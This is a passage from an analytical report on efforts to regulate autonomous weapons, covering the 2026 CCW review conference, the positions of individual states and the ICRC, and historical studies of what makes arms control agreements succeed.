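Supporters of a ban may have to choose between a strict treaty without the main producers and a weaker one that includes them. Wan and colleagues favour an Oslo-style process because standards tend to spread after some states adopt them. Governments that prefer the CCW reply that rules should bind the countries that have the weapons.

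States have tried both regulating and banning landmines. The CCW protocol of 1996 allows mines but requires precautions, such as fences and warning signs around many minefields, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all accepted it. India and Pakistan still laid large minefields along their border in 2001 and 2002, and Russia has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. None of the five joined the Ottawa treaty, which bans antipersonnel mines, but its members destroyed tens of millions of them, and the treaty probably helped keep production and trade low for about 25 years. On this evidence the ban achieved more, even though the countries now leaving it are among those most likely to need mines.

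It might do less for autonomous weapons. Suppose that countries outside a strict treaty own 90 of every 100 such weapons. If the members give up their ten and stigma persuades the others to give up a tenth of theirs, the treaty removes 19. A weaker agreement that everyone joined would do as well if it prevented the dangerous use of 19 weapons in every 100. A requirement for "control and human judgement" that each government interprets for itself might prevent almost nothing, but a firm limit on targets or flight time could easily do better than the strict treaty.

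The strict treaty would have the most influence over weapons made for export, because each country that joins is a lost customer. Russia and Ukraine make drones mainly for their own war, so losing customers would matter little to them. A ban would probably do more to discourage companies in countries at peace, and to stop members from buying autonomous weapons they do not yet depend on.

A weak agreement can also precede a stricter one. Project Ploughshares found that less restrictive agreements came before all six of the disarmament treaties it examined. But all six were successes, so the study leaves out weak agreements that no stricter treaty followed. States can join both kinds of agreement. Many belong to both landmine agreements and in practice follow the stricter one.

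## The 2026 Geneva conference and the positions of states

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) hold a review conference about every five years. When the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, the mandate of the Group of Governmental Experts was about to run out, and the parties had to decide what the group should do next. Most states wanted it to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. After an all-night session, the conference told the group to write "an instrument" by 2028 but left open whether it would be legally binding.

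### The deadline, the report and the October vote

In 2023, ten years after the CCW parties first agreed to hold talks, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to agree on a binding treaty by 2026. In March 2026, Robert in den Bosch, chair of the expert group, conceded that states would realistically miss that deadline, according to Al-Monitor (2026). He was struggling to get consensus even on non-binding elements.

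The experts' July draft report contained four paragraphs of prohibitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) most wanted to keep the one that would have banned the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack the user cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. The experts removed that paragraph before adopting the report on 4 September.

States disagree about how much of a prohibition remains. France told a preparatory meeting that month that the report contains "clear prohibitions", as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records. Brazil complained that the experts had diluted them. The ICRC later concluded that the group had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law and had not agreed on the content of any prohibition or restriction, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず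 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese account based on the conference documents. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the surviving prohibitions come from existing law, which binds states regardless of the experts' work.

The report still lists practical measures. States should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and, where feasible, make it possible to stop the weapon. They should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much.

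On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, where every UN member can vote on disarmament questions, called on the CCW parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

The vote overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be voluntary. Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' statements for the campaign against these weapons, counts 130 states in favour of a binding instrument. Support is weaker among the 26 countries that were most active at the experts' March session, of which 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position.

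### Four timetables

The table compares the main proposals with what the conference adopted.

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in one year |
| Peru's ambassador | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 30 days over two years |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
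| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 20 days over two years |

### The governments that wanted a protocol

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious proposal. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their plan, under which the experts would have met three times in 2027 and submitted a draft protocol the same year. The proposal listed no specific prohibitions. Negotiators were to build on the elements agreed in September.

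The seven argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements by negotiating, because another round of discussion would only repeat the last one. Austria had already told the preparatory meeting that a further "deliberative mandate" would solve nothing. New Zealand wanted common obligations that would last. Panama doubted that the group was worth keeping without a mandate to negotiate. It suggested that if states only renewed the old mandate, they should cut the group's meetings to five days a year.

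Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, was to chair the committee handling the subject, so he needed a proposal that more governments could accept. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Schialer's draft mandate of 23 October kept the goal of a protocol but allowed two years. Peru had said in September that the next mandate should be bold enough to achieve something and balanced enough to win broad support.

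France and Germany moved closer to the states that want a treaty during the autumn. In September France said the new mandate "could be" one for negotiations but offered to work on any text that might win consensus. It wanted experts to spend more time on legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on what a weapon may change during its mission, testing and accountability. Germany called the September report an excellent result and said only that it looked forward to discussing the next step. On 22 October both joined a group of 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

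Pakistan has called for a ban since 2013, partly because it expects autonomous weapons to make wars easier to start. It told the conference that the decision on the mandate "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, submitted a paper urging the parties to pursue a binding instrument quickly. India belongs to the movement, but its national position is different.

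### The governments that wanted less

In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued that a non-binding document would be best because governments could revise it as technology and military practice change, and could apply it at once without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It added that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It did not oppose writing a document, and in a 2024 submission to the UN it had accepted that the experts' mandate pointed towards "the ultimate goal of producing an instrument".

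Speed is a fair argument for a voluntary text, since treaties often take years to enter into force. But a government can drop a voluntary commitment as quickly as it adopts one, and the American timetable was the slowest proposed. States can also have flexibility without giving up binding rules. Switzerland, which wanted a binding instrument, was open to combining binding rules with political commitments, so that general duties could go into a protocol and technical detail into a text that is easier to change.

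Russia sees no need for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its own forms of human control. It also claimed that autonomous weapons have big advantages for compliance with humanitarian law. Russia nevertheless praised the CCW as the best place to discuss these weapons and warned that moving the discussion to another forum would be "counterproductive". Keeping it in the CCW suits Russia because it has a veto there that it would lose in a body that votes.

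Israel, like Russia and the United States, opposed a timetable for binding rules. In September it had also objected to the separate ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects.

India asked for a mandate with enough time for "structured and systematic" deliberation, and for a forum where governments could compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. It worried that rules might hamper legitimate research and peaceful uses, and wanted states to avoid stigmatising the technology. It also said that countries "inhabit different security realities".

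China's position is less clear. It told the preparatory meeting that it supports the continuous development of rules within the CCW, and asked for a mandate acceptable to all. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, with features such as being impossible to stop and able to evolve by learning. Few armies would want such weapons, so China could support this ban and give up almost nothing.

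Britain welcomed the September report and wanted the next stage to "preserve the consensus". It did not join the 50 states in October, and it has argued in the past that existing international law is sufficient. Ukraine depends on armed drones more than almost any other country, but it did not vote against the October resolution, which five countries opposed.

Singapore made perhaps the best argument for patience. It called a binding instrument the "gold standard" but said that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. Japan took a similar view in 2024, telling the UN that it wanted effective rules and not legally binding provisions. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because nobody can say when a treaty would no longer be premature. The states that Singapore wanted to include could keep it "premature" indefinitely by refusing to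 join.

### What the Red Cross proposed

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot predict and those that target people, and restrict all others. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, accepted the draft report as a good enough basis for negotiations and offered wording for what the draft lacked.

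The proposed ban would apply to any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty. The ban would also cover any other weapon with a target profile that represents people. It would apply to how an army uses a weapon as well as to how engineers designed it, so an army could not avoid the ban by loading a human profile into a drone built to target tanks.

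The ICRC gave three reasons. It found it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not risk killing civilians, or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. It expected police forces to acquire them too, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. It also feared that armed groups and criminals would get hold of them.

Weapons that attack objects would remain legal within limits. The draft report already had measures on human judgement and control, and the ICRC wanted to add that the target must be a military objective "by nature", such as a warship or a missile. It gave the example of a civilian bus, which becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers but may be back on its normal route by the time the weapon strikes. The experts had removed the "by nature" restriction from an earlier draft.

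The ban on targeting people would deprive armies of some useful weapons, such as an automatic gun that guards a minefield or a sealed border, where it is very unlikely to encounter a civilian. It would also not fully solve the problem of surrender, because a tank is a military objective by nature even if its crew is trying to give up, and a drone that recognises tanks may not recognise a white flag. Still, the rule covers the cases where software is most likely to make a fatal mistake, and a soldier can understand it without knowing how the software works.

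### What the campaigners wanted

Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition of campaign groups, asked for a one-year deadline. It said a mandate to produce anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". The text the parties adopted in November did not meet that standard. Human Rights Watch called the November conference a decisive moment and wanted states to use it to open negotiations on a new law.

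The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the film "Slaughterbots", tried to show that the public supported its position. Løvold cites a survey the institute published with the polling company Dynata in October, in which 94 per cent of British respondents favoured a treaty on AI weapons. Support was similarly strong in France and Germany. The British figure does not show how many respondents would still want their country to join if Russia did not.

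### How the mandate changed, 16 to 21 November

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the conference's first morning, during a dispute over the rights of observers. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They also failed to agree on the opening part of their final declaration or to formally review how the convention was working, which is the purpose of a review conference.

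Schialer's plan for a protocol by 2028 nevertheless had a clear majority early in the week, and about a dozen states backed the one-year version. Halfway through, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The text then weakened step by step. The sequence below comes from Løvold, who works for the campaign group Lex International and is not a neutral observer. He relies partly on what delegates told him, because the final sessions were closed. But the Guardian and the Associated Press also describe Russia as the main obstacle.

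| Time | What the experts would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" | A protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | "Negotiate" | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | "Negotiate" | A protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
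| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

Nobody seemed sure what a "framework protocol" was, because the CCW is itself a framework to which states attach protocols. Treaty supporters dropped the word "protocol" during the night, hoping to win over Russia and the United States. Russia still objected to "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. He also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", which was odd because the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons". The talks ended just before 5 a.m., according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva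 After Russian Objections* (2026).

The loss of "protocol" probably matters more than the change of verb, which got most of the attention. "Elaborate" is compatible with a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the convention five years later. A protocol to the CCW would bind the states that join it, while an "instrument" might be a list of good practices. Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" means the experts do not have to include any.

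Under the adopted mandate, the experts will set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to autonomous weapons and explain how to put them into practice. They will examine whether that law needs to be codified or developed. Their report must recommend a legal status for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference also formally endorsed the elements agreed in September.

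### Whether this was progress

The Associated Press reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but said the glass might be half empty. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), tired negotiators told reporters that the agreement was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still function.

The experts' new mandate is to write an instrument, rather than formulate elements of one as before. They have two years, compared with three under the previous mandate. The United States did not get its five-year plan or a decision that the result must be voluntary. For the first time, the experts also have to say whether the rules should be binding.

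The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity, though it saw the large majority in favour of negotiations as a strong signal. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, called it an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

The critics have the better case, because a voluntary document is much easier to reach than a binding protocol, even though the mandate appears neutral between them. The experts decide by consensus, so they can recommend a protocol only if neither the United States nor Russia objects, and the parties would then have to adopt it by consensus in 2028. A voluntary document also needs consensus, but the United States asked for one, and supporters of a treaty may find it hard to reject if the alternative is nothing.

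The consensus rule also gives opponents more power than they need to protect themselves, because a protocol binds only the states that accept it. The protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026, and 17 members of the convention had not joined. Russia could have let the others negotiate a protocol and then declined to join. It presumably expects that a protocol would put pressure on it anyway, by making its weapons look illegitimate or by leading its customers and partners to give them up.

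### The meetings of 2027 and the other routes

The experts will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Their chair will report on progress to the parties' annual meeting on 10–12 November, and the final report is due a year later. States that want a treaty can work within this process, look for a way round the consensus rule or leave the CCW.

Article 8 of the convention offers one way around the veto. Any party may propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees (65 of the 128 parties), the UN must call a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots (2026) drew attention to this route in August, and Panama said in September that it was worth exploring. More than enough parties for a majority, 70, had already said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text, though some may have meant negotiations that the major powers would join. Article 8 also requires a conference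 to adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980. Opponents could therefore attend and claim the same veto.

The General Assembly decides by vote and could call a negotiating conference that also votes, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The 163 votes for the October resolution would be more than enough to call one. However, the resolution asked the CCW to negotiate, so governments could support it without agreeing to move the talks elsewhere, and several clearly would not agree to that. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against moving the subject to another forum, because splitting the talks could deepen divisions. South Korea wanted all the major states in the same room. Brazil called the CCW the best path but added that the goal of a protocol "cannot be indefinitely postponed".

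A group of willing states could also start its own process, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. In den Bosch warned in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW failed to agree. Such a group could move faster than the Assembly, choose its own rules and proceed without states that oppose a ban. But it would begin with fewer states and less money, and Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly not take part.

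Belgium warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW. Løvold thinks that point has already come, and that states serious about rules must now pursue them elsewhere. More cautious governments can use the March session as a test. If Russia and the United States refuse even to discuss prohibitions there, supporters of a treaty could bring a resolution for a negotiating conference to the Assembly that autumn. If they wait for the experts' final report, a conference would probably not open before 2029, sixteen years after states first agreed to talk.

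## What comparative studies say makes arms control succeed

Governments that want rules on autonomous weapons still have to decide which rules to pursue, in the CCW or outside it. Comparative studies of many past attempts to control weapons give some idea of which rules might hold, but they define success differently. Lamberth and Scharre count an agreement as a success if it restrains what states build or do, even temporarily. The military lawyer Sean Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, looks at whether states accept a rule at all. The political scientist James Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, measures whether armies obey the rules in war. A rule can do well by one standard and badly by another. For example, states have written extensive law to protect civilians, but armies obeyed it less than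 the law on any other subject Morrow studied.

### Usefulness and horror

Lamberth and Scharre argue that states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, but they are also far more useful to the states that have them, so nuclear disarmament remains out of reach while nearly every country has renounced gas.

For arms control to succeed, states must want a rule, understand what it forbids, be able to follow it in battle and be able to check that others are following it. It also helps if only a few countries have to agree. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that rules which armies can easily break by accident rarely last. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany held back from bombing each other's cities, but this restraint collapsed after German bombers strayed off course and hit central London by mistake in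 August 1940 and Britain bombed Berlin in reply. Lamberth and Scharre also conclude that complete bans generally hold up better in war than rules with exceptions.

These factors come from historical cases going back to ancient bans on poison, not from a statistical test. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a longer version of the study, builds on earlier lists by Watts and by Rebecca Crootof, who both treat a weapon's effectiveness as probably the most important factor.

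A weapon's military effectiveness is hard to judge even in hindsight. Watts thinks chemical weapons were easy to ban partly because they never offered much military advantage. Lamberth and Scharre think that gas is useful, because it makes soldiers wear masks that restrict their breathing and spoil their aim, but that most states gave it up anyway. Scholars still disagree about gas a century after the First World War, so governments can hardly be sure how useful autonomous weapons will be in ten years. The reasoning can also become circular, because anyone can explain a successful ban afterwards by saying that the weapon wasn't much use.

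Watts reviewed the history of 13 kinds of weapon and identified six traits that affect whether states accept rules.

| Trait | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | States resist rules | Incendiary weapons can reach soldiers in bunkers and remain legal against troops |
| Novelty | Mixed | States banned bombing from balloons for five years in 1899 but resisted limits on submarines |
| Wide deployment | States resist bans but may accept limits on use | Blinding lasers were easier to ban because no army had fielded them |
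| Wounds that doctors can treat in the usual way | States resist rules | Ordinary bullets remain legal, but fragments that X-rays cannot detect do not |
| Disruptiveness | States resist rules | A medieval Church ban on crossbows, which threatened mounted nobles, failed |
| Notoriety | States become more willing to accept rules | Landmines, after a long public campaign |

Autonomous weapons have several of the traits that make states resist regulation. They cause ordinary wounds, they can reach targets despite jamming, and cheap ones can destroy expensive tanks. In *Autonomous weapons: Regulation tolerant or regulation resistant?* (2016), Watts applied his list of these traits to them and thought states were unlikely to accept either a ban or a specific rule with wide membership soon. His main reason was uncertainty about how effective the weapons would be. His forecast has held for ten years,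 but some of that uncertainty has gone. Drones that finish an attack without a radio link have proved effective in Ukraine, and by Watts's reasoning this should make armies resist regulation even more.

Watts concedes that politics, timing and personalities can matter more than the weapon itself. He also treats landmines as evidence that a patient campaign can persuade states to give up a useful weapon. Withdrawals from the landmine treaty since 2025 weaken that example.

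### Reciprocity in 48 wars

Morrow's study is the most systematic of these. It covers wars between states, 48 according to Lamberth and Scharre, from the Boxer Rebellion in 1900 to the Gulf War in 1991. The underlying dataset, described in Morrow and Jo (2006), records how each country treated each of its enemies on nine subjects, including prisoners, civilians, aerial bombing, and chemical and biological weapons. Germany's treatment of French prisoners in the First World War and France's treatment of German prisoners are separate cases. Among the 947 cases with evidence, Morrow found full compliance in 41 per cent, high compliance in 32 per cent, low compliance in 21 per cent and noncompliance in 6 per cent.

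Enemies tended to comply to a similar degree. Morrow's figures allow 533 comparisons between two opposing sides on a single subject. Both sides had the same level of compliance in 290 of these (54%), and they were more than one level apart in only 38. If their behaviour had been unrelated, about a third would have matched. The two sides' compliance was more closely related when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Morrow infers that states comply partly because they expect the enemy to respond to violations with similar ones, and that a treaty helps by making clear what both sides have accepted.

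Lamberth and Scharre go too far in writing that violations by one side "almost always" led to violations by the other. Morrow himself says that reciprocity often fails and that responses generally do not match the original violation. North Korea, for example, had no real means of retaliating for the bombing of its cities in the Korean War. An armed group without autonomous weapons would be in much the same position against a state that had them.

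German prison camps in the Second World War illustrate both the pattern and its limits. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's later book, notes that about 4 per cent of Western prisoners died in these camps, compared with 57 per cent of Soviet prisoners. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the convention on prisoners of war, and the Soviet Union had not. But Nazi leaders also considered Slavs racially inferior and planned a war of annihilation in the east, so reciprocity cannot explain the whole difference.

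Compliance also depended on who could break the rules. Armies complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons, because soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders issue it. They complied worst with the rules protecting civilians, whom any soldier with a rifle can shoot. When individual soldiers commit crimes, the enemy may mistake them for government policy and retaliate. If drone crews can switch on an autonomous mode themselves, a ban on it might be about as hard to enforce as the rules on prisoners. If only a central office can install the mode, enforcing the ban would be more like enforcing the one on gas.

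In the later book, *Order within Anarchy*, Morrow reports that violations tend to come early in a war. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore probably face its hardest test soon after fighting began, when states might still expect a new weapon to bring a quick victory.

Morrow had no complete record of who broke a rule first and who responded, so he could not observe retaliation directly. When specialist histories of chemical warfare did not mention a country using gas, his team recorded full compliance. Chilton adds that the study leaves out civil wars, which are now more common than wars between states. Nearly every state has ratified the Geneva Conventions, so ratification now reveals little about who intends to obey them. Ratification of a new treaty could reveal more, but Chilton warns that it would not if other governments pressured reluctant states into joining.

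Reciprocity is an awkward basis for humanitarian law, which generally requires armies to protect civilians and prisoners even if the enemy does not. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* describes a broader form of reciprocity, in which soldiers show restraint partly because they want their enemies and the world to see them as lawful. Morrow found little such restraint when the other side was flouting the rules. An army deliberately kept treating the wounded humanely while its enemy frequently committed major violations in only seven cases.

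### Treaties without oversight

Wan and colleagues used an Uppsala University database to sort 128 arms control agreements, dating from 1817 to 2021, by how they deal with compliance. Some give an independent body the right to check, some require states to report on themselves, and others only let states raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent, has no oversight.

New inspection regimes have become rare. Seventeen agreements with independent verification date from the 1990s, none from the 2000s and two from the 2010s, including New START, which has now expired. Wan and colleagues conclude that states accept inspections only when they feel highly vulnerable to one another but have some mutual trust. This fits the end of the Cold War, but their count of agreements by decade cannot establish why states accepted inspections.

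They did this work at a two-day research event, using a simple method that counts each agreement once, so an 1817 limit on warships on the Great Lakes weighs as much as the Chemical Weapons Convention. The count also does not measure success. The ban on blinding lasers has held so far without inspectors. Trabucco worries more about weak enforcement, which she thinks makes the law on expanding bullets fragile, and she thinks strong institutions helped the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both views can be right if inspectors matter most for weapons that states would gain a lot by hiding.

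Lamberth and Scharre also found that an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether it succeeds. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union showed restraint in deploying neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons without any formal agreement. This seems to support the American preference for a voluntary document on autonomous weapons. But Morrow's finding about ratification suggests that legal status does matter, at least for rules that armies must keep during a war.

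### Norms and experts

Maas draws two hopeful lessons from nuclear history. States can slow the spread of a weapon by building norms into institutions, and organised groups of experts can help start arms control.

McNamara cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of such a norm and argues that stigma discourages governments from operating outside it. He calls this the "nuclear taboo", though Nina Tannenwald uses the term for the taboo against using nuclear weapons. The stigma against having them is weaker. In 2008, after the United States lobbied for it, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its usual rule on safeguards, even though India was still outside the treaty.

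Experts can contribute to arms control, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 shows. In the 1960s American scientists argued that defences against missiles would only lead the other side to build more missiles. They discussed this with Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, which were private meetings between scientists. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the argument in 1967, but five years later his government signed the treaty. The defences of the time were also expensive and unreliable, which made the scientists' advice easier to accept.

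AI researchers such as Stuart Russell have tried to play a similar part. McNamara warns that AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists who worked on government programmes, and that these ties could distort their advice. Governments can also ignore experts, as the delegations in Geneva did over "traceability".

### Whether nuclear analogies mislead

Some critics believe that comparing AI with nuclear weapons does more harm than good. As McNamara explains their case, officials who face an unfamiliar technology look to a familiar one, and may end up with rules designed for nuclear weapons even though AI is, for instance, much easier to copy. McNamara adds that talk of an arms race can intensify the competition, because leaders come to think their country will lose its status as a great power if it falls behind in AI. Vladimir Putin has compared Russia's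 AI industry to the Soviet nuclear weapons programme.

Lamberth and Scharre offer the critics some historical support. They see the closest parallel to military AI in the decades around 1900, when governments tried to control aircraft, submarines and gas without knowing how armies would use them. In 1899 states banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but at Ypres in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters instead. The leading powers held arms control talks in 18 years between 1868 and 1938, with modest results. This period is probably a better analogy for autonomous weapons than the atomic bomb, though hardly more encouraging.

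McNamara argues that nuclear history offers lessons beyond the control of uranium. He recommends a Cold War idea called "graduated reciprocation in tension reduction", in which one power takes a voluntary step to reduce a danger and tries to persuade its rivals to do the same. He thinks the European Union might go first, since it puts less emphasis on military AI than the United States, China or Russia.

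Péczeli also thinks governments can adapt the methods of nuclear arms control. She would restrict the most dangerous uses of new technologies rather than their development. For example, states could promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems, or keep their satellites at least 700 kilometres from another country's high-altitude early-warning satellites. Lamberth and Scharre's proposed rules for uncrewed ships are inspired by the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules for the two navies to operate safely near each other but did not limit their fleets.

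These proposals make sense for rivals at peace, because both sides want to avoid an accidental war. They offer much less to infantry under attack from autonomous drones, because the two sides are already fighting. But the critics' case is weaker for weapons than for AI in general, since a rule about how armies choose targets does not have to control every company that trains an image-recognition program.

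### Three possible rules

The table applies Lamberth and Scharre's factors to a ban on letting machines start a nuclear launch, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a general duty to keep weapons under human control. The ratings are the author's judgement. "Good" means that the factor makes success more likely.

| Factor | No machine-initiated nuclear launch | No autonomous weapons that target people | General duty of human control |
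|---|---|---|---|
| Low military cost | Good: leaders want to keep this decision | Fair: armies could still use piloted drones against soldiers, but jamming would stop more of them | Poor: it could slow many kinds of weapon |
| Horror | Good: a mistake could kill millions | Good: many people dread a machine choosing whom to kill | Fair: it also covers anti-missile guns, which alarm few people |
| Clarity | Good: a person must order the launch | Fair: a soldier on foot is a clear case, but a truck full of soldiers is not | Poor: states disagree about what control means |
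| Ability to comply | Good: a few commanders run a tightly controlled system | Fair: software may mistake a person for an object | Poor: thousands of operators would have to use real judgement under pressure |
| Verification | Poor: command systems are secret | Poor: a victim's wounds do not show who chose the target | Poor: careful and careless approval look the same from outside |
| Few parties needed | Good: nine states have nuclear weapons | Poor: dozens of states and many armed groups could build these weapons | Poor: every army with such weapons would have to take part |

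Adding up the ratings would be misleading because some factors matter more than others. What states would give up militarily probably matters most. Poor verification is less damaging to the nuclear rule than to the others, because every government has its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. Péczeli argues from the 1921–22 Washington naval conference that states most easily agree to limits that match decisions they have already made, which also favours the nuclear rule.

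Violations of the ban on targeting people would be easier to recognise than violations of a general duty, an advantage the table does not show. This matters because reciprocity works better when each side can recognise a violation. Investigators who recover a drone might find software for detecting people, which would be grounds for suspicion but not proof, since a piloted drone could carry similar software. They could not tell from the wreckage how carefully an operator thought before approving an attack.

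Some of these ratings could change. If autonomous drones came to dominate infantry combat, the ban on targeting people would be rated "poor" on military cost, and its supporters would have to rely mainly on horror at the weapons, as campaigners against landmines did. The general duty would be rated higher on clarity and ability to comply if states attached numbers to it, such as a limit of ten minutes' searching per flight. Armies could understand and follow that limit, although other countries would still struggle to check it.
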